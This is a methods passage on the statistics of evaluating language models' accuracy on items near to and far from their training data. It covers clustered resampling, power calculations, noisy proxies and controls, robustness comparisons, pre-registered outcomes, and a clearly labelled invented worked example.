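Models tend to get items from the same template right or wrong together, so 50 such items provide less evidence than 50 unrelated ones. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reanalysed GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 new versions of each of 100 school mathematics problems. When they gave each problem its own adjustment, like $u_{t(i)}$, only 8 of 20 open-weight models did significantly worse on the new versions.

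The new versions also contained larger numbers. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. But larger numbers are rarer in text as well as harder to calculate with, so this control may have removed part of a real effect of distance. The comparison also used only 100 original problems, so it could easily have missed a drop of a few points in the other 12 models.

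They got their error bars by resampling, and a tester can do the same:

1. Draw templates at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. Keep every item and attempt from each template drawn, and run the regressions again.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the estimates of $\beta_d$ is the 95% confidence interval.

Treating related items as independent can make the error bars far too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error for a reading test with many questions about each passage. It was three times as large when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage as when it treated them as independent.

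Adding items doesn't reduce errors that come from a single prompt or grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined a safety test in which other language models graded the answers. The choice of grader accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average score. Items whose answers a program can check avoid this problem. On MMLU, which needs no grader, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty and the wording of the prompt for under 3%.

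NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. The conjecture is about the wider set, so the error bars have to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In its report AI 800-3, NIST applied regressions of this general kind to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks.

### How many items and attempts

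Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. It works equally well for the near and far versions of an item:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_{\text{near}}^2/K + \sigma_{\text{far}}^2/K}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $K$ is the number of attempts at each version, and $\delta$ is the smallest accuracy gap the test should detect. The true gap varies between pairs with variance $\omega^2$, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance between attempts at one item. The number 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size $\delta$.

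Suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the rates for near and far versions correlate at 0.5. Then each $\sigma^2$ is 1/6 and $\omega^2$ is 1/12. (Miller uses 1/9 for the same correlation, which appears to be a slip. His example of 969 questions for a three-point difference would need only 727.) To detect a gap of 10 percentage points, the tester needs:

| Attempts at each version | Pairs | Total responses |
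|---|---|---|
| 1 | 328 | 656 |
| 5 | 118 | 1,180 |
| 30 | 75 | 4,500 |

For testing the accuracy claim alone, it is most efficient to use many items with one attempt each. Messing found the same on MMLU, where asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a better use of the same budget. But testing the scatter claim requires repeated attempts. At 50% accuracy, 30 attempts give about 15 wrong answers to compare.

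The tester needs more pairs when some of them share a template. If each template supplies three pairs whose gaps correlate at 0.3, the number of pairs has to be multiplied by $1 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.6$. That makes 120 pairs from 40 templates, or 7,200 responses. The tester can run a pilot with about 20 pairs to replace the assumed variances with measured ones, then use the same formula to calculate how many pairs are needed to detect a change in $s_i$.

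### What a noisy proxy does to the slope

Suppose the proxy equals the true distance $D$ plus random noise $U$. Its reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the true distance, which equals the square of the correlation $r$ between the two:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Var}(D)}{\text{Var}(D) + \text{Var}(U)} = r^2.$$

In a simple linear regression, the estimated slope is $\lambda$ times the true slope. The noise spreads the items out along the distance axis without changing their accuracy, which flattens the fitted line. If the proxy correlates 0.6 with true distance, its reliability $\lambda$ is 0.36, and a true slope of −0.5 is estimated as −0.18.

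How much the slope shrinks depends on the proxy's units. Many testers standardise a proxy by dividing it by its standard deviation, which removes the extra spread. Like the correlation between distance and accuracy, the slope then shrinks only by a factor of $r$, to −0.30. Logistic regressions like the first one above behave roughly the same way.

A second proxy makes it possible to estimate the noise. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) studies this problem in political science, where researchers use short quizzes to measure traits such as political knowledge. If two proxies have independent errors of equal size, the correlation between them equals their reliability. Dividing a standardised slope by the square root of that correlation gives the true slope. The table shows what happens to a true slope of −0.5 when both proxies correlate 0.6 with true distance,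 and therefore 0.36 with each other.

| Method | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| One proxy, in the same units as true distance | −0.18 |
| One standardised proxy | −0.30 |
| Standardised average of two proxies | −0.36 |
| One standardised proxy divided by $\sqrt{0.36}$ | −0.50 |
| Two standardised proxies in an ordinary instrumental-variables regression | −0.83 |

Instrumental variables (last row) are a standard remedy for noisy measurements, but they overcorrect when the proxies are standardised. In survey data on whether people see voting as a duty, Jerzak and Jessee got a slope on political knowledge of 0.42 without correction, 1.14 with uncorrected instrumental variables, and 0.62 with their own correction.

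The method fails if the two proxies share errors. Counts in web text and log-probabilities from an unrelated open-weight model can both miss a closed model's private post-training data, though they otherwise seem like a good combination. If shared errors raised the correlation between the proxies from 0.36 to 0.6, the corrected correlation would reach only −0.39. A circular score, which partly measures the tested model's own uncertainty, would make the problem worse.

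Correction also makes the estimated slope less precise. Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, gives a medical example in which correction changed the slope from −0.43 to −0.57. The width of the confidence interval grew from 0.08 to 0.42 because only 2% of the participants had a second measurement. Berglund adds that a tester who only wants to know whether the slope is zero can skip the correction, since zero multiplied by the reliability is still zero. But at a reliability of 0.36, the tester needs almost three times as many items to detect a real slope, or about 330 pairs instead of 120.

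### How a poor control creates a false effect

Noise in the measure of difficulty is more dangerous because it can make distance seem to lower accuracy when it has no effect. Suppose that only difficulty lowers accuracy, and that far items tend to be harder. A noisy control for difficulty removes only part of the effect of difficulty, and some of the rest appears in the regression as an effect of distance.

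*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. The two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, only reduced it to 0.33. In 10,000 repeats, controlling for the ratings left a statistically significant false effect 92% of the time.

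Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, work through the algebra of the same problem. Let $r_{db}$ be the correlation between distance and difficulty, $r_{by}$ the correlation between difficulty and accuracy, and $R$ the reliability of the difficulty measure. If distance has no effect, their model implies a false standardised slope of

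$$\frac{r_{db}\,r_{by}\,(1-R)}{1 - R\,r_{db}^2}.$$

With $r_{db} = 0.5$ and $r_{by} = -0.6$, the false slope is −0.30 without a control, −0.20 with a control whose reliability is 0.4, and −0.08 with one whose reliability is 0.8. Averaging solving times over more people raises the reliability. If one person's solving time has a reliability of 0.4, the average of six people's times has a reliability of 0.8.

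More items make the false slope more precise but not smaller, so they don't help. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios with 3,000 observations, false effects were significant 48% of the time when reliability was 0.4 and 16% of the time when it was 0.8. They also concluded that a moderately reliable measure can be worse than a very unreliable one. Zoh and colleagues traced this result to the assumption that the predictor and the control are equally reliable. When only the control becomes more reliable, the false effect always shrinks.

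The formula also shows the benefit of using matched pairs. If the near and far versions are equally hard, $r_{db}$ is zero and so is the false slope, even if difficulty is measured poorly.

### Ceilings, floors and sudden breaks

A drop of 0.5 in the log-odds takes accuracy from 50% to 38%, but only from 99.5% to 99.2%. In percentage points, distance would therefore seem to matter less to a stronger model even if its effect on the log-odds were the same. The logistic regression avoids this problem by working in log-odds, but it can't make up for missing data. If a model succeeds on all 30 attempts at both versions of an item, its error rate on each could be anything from 0 to about 10%, so the test could miss a real difference between them. The tester should therefore report how many items the model got right on none or all of the 30 attempts.

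To look for a collapse at a boundary, as Kimuya and colleagues predict, the tester can add a step to the first regression:

$$\beta_c\,[\,d_i > c\,].$$

The bracket equals 1 for items beyond distance $c$ and 0 for the rest. With enough candidates for $c$, one of them will fit well by chance, so the tester should choose $c$ using half of the templates and estimate $\beta_c$ using the other half.

The items on both sides of the boundary also have to be of the same kind. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports accuracy at five levels of increasingly severe changes to test items. Accuracy declined gradually up to level 4 and fell sharply at level 5, where o4-mini scored 65%, compared with 98% on unchanged items. But level 5 included questions with impossible premises, which all four models nearly always got wrong. The sharp drop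 may therefore be due to the new type of question rather than the severity of the change.

Noise in the proxy has the opposite effect and can hide a real break. Suppose accuracy drops from 90% to 10% exactly at the median distance. If true distance and the proxy both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.6, the proxy puts about 30% of the items in the wrong half. Accuracy would then average 66% in the near half and 34% in the far half, and a plot of accuracy against the proxy would show a smooth decline.

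### Comparing models with different training data

A stronger model will usually do better on both near and far items, so its score on the far ones doesn't show whether it copes better with distance. Taori and colleagues addressed this for image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Their measure, effective robustness, is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

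$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - f(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

The function $f$ comes from fitting a straight line to the log-odds of many models' scores. If that line predicts 71% on shifted images for a model with 80% accuracy on ordinary images, and the model gets 75%, its effective robustness is 4 percentage points. Most methods meant to make models more robust gave little or no gain on this measure. At high accuracy, the main exceptions were models trained on much more data.

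*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a flaw in this measure. A model trained on data from a different source than the ordinary test set does relatively badly on that test, which lowers its predicted accuracy on the shifted test and makes it look robust. When the researchers compared models trained on one image collection with models trained on another, each group looked more robust if the ordinary test came from the other group's collection.

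They proposed predicting shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests, one for each collection:

$$\log\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}}{1-\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}} = w_1 \log\frac{\text{acc}_1}{1-\text{acc}_1} + w_2 \log\frac{\text{acc}_2}{1-\text{acc}_2} + b.$$

For models trained on LAION, a large set of captioned web images, average effective robustness fell from 6.0 percentage points to zero, so the apparent advantage had come from the choice of test. Some models outside the fitted group kept an advantage, including one family that stayed 7.5 points above the prediction on one test set.

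The 2023 method is hard to use on closed models because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, it requires full knowledge of every model's training distribution. They also fitted their equation to more than a hundred models for each comparison. The straight line isn't guaranteed either, since other researchers have found shifts on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Comparisons between closed models also face the versioning and credit assignment problems that Michaelov and colleagues describe.

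A tester can take near items from several sources, such as school exercises, web forums and programming sites, and check whether the models rank in the same order whichever source is used for the near score. If they don't, the comparison reflects the choice of near items more than the models. Comparing near and far items within one model avoids most of this problem.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. A model made 30 attempts at each version in six pairs, and every pair comes from a different template. The extra distance is in powers of ten, so a far version with an extra distance of 3 is a thousand times rarer than its partner. Scatter, $s_i$, is the share of pairs of wrong attempts that disagree.

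| Pair | Extra distance | Right, near | Right, far | Scatter, near | Scatter, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 15 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2 | 21 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 12 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 9 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 2 | 21 | 21 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Six pairs are too few for the full regressions, but we can illustrate the method with simple differences. Accuracy falls from 67% to 47%, an average gap of −20 percentage points. The six gaps have a standard deviation of 15.5, so the standard error is $15.5/\sqrt{6} = 6.3$. The 95% interval runs from −36 to −4, using a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 1.96 because there are so few pairs. A line fitted through the origin gives a drop of about 8 points for each tenfold decrease in frequency.

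The wrong answers are no more scattered. The average change in $s_i$ is −0.01, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.03. Other measures of inconsistency would have led to different conclusions. The chance that any two attempts disagree rises from 0.49 to 0.60 because the model now mixes right and wrong answers more evenly. Error-incoherence falls from 0.74 to 0.57 because there are more errors.

Suppose people took 40% longer on the far version of pair 5, which means the pair wasn't well matched. Without that pair, the average gap is −16 points, and the interval runs from −33 to 1, so it no longer excludes zero. A tester who decided whether to drop the pair after seeing the scores could therefore choose the conclusion.

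### Outcomes to fix in advance

For that reason, the tester should write down the rules for dropping items, the regressions and the outcomes that would decide the question before collecting any data. The method of calculating significance can also change the result. Długosz and colleagues first used a quicker method, which would have added two models to their eight. A tester who examines several models should correct for the number of tests, since about one in twenty will look significant by chance even if there is no effect.

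The thresholds below match the power calculation, which assumed a gap of 10 percentage points. The threshold of 0.10 for scatter is a judgement, and a pilot should check that the test is large enough to detect a change of that size.

| Claim | Supports it | Counts against it | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: models get fewer items right as distance grows | The whole interval for $\beta_d$ is below zero | The interval for the gap between near and far items excludes a drop of 10 points or more | The interval includes both zero and a 10-point drop, or the model gets nearly everything right or wrong |
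| Scatter: wrong answers disagree more as distance grows | The whole interval for the effect of distance on $s_i$ is above zero, whatever happens to error-incoherence | The interval excludes a rise of 0.10 or more between near and far items | Near items produce too few wrong answers to compare |
| Causal: distance itself produces these effects | The effect appears within matched pairs that people find equally hard, grows with the difference in distance, and holds for two independent proxies | The effect appears across unrelated items, but the interval within matched pairs excludes a 10-point drop and a 0.10 rise in $s_i$ | People find the far versions harder, or the two proxies give different answers |
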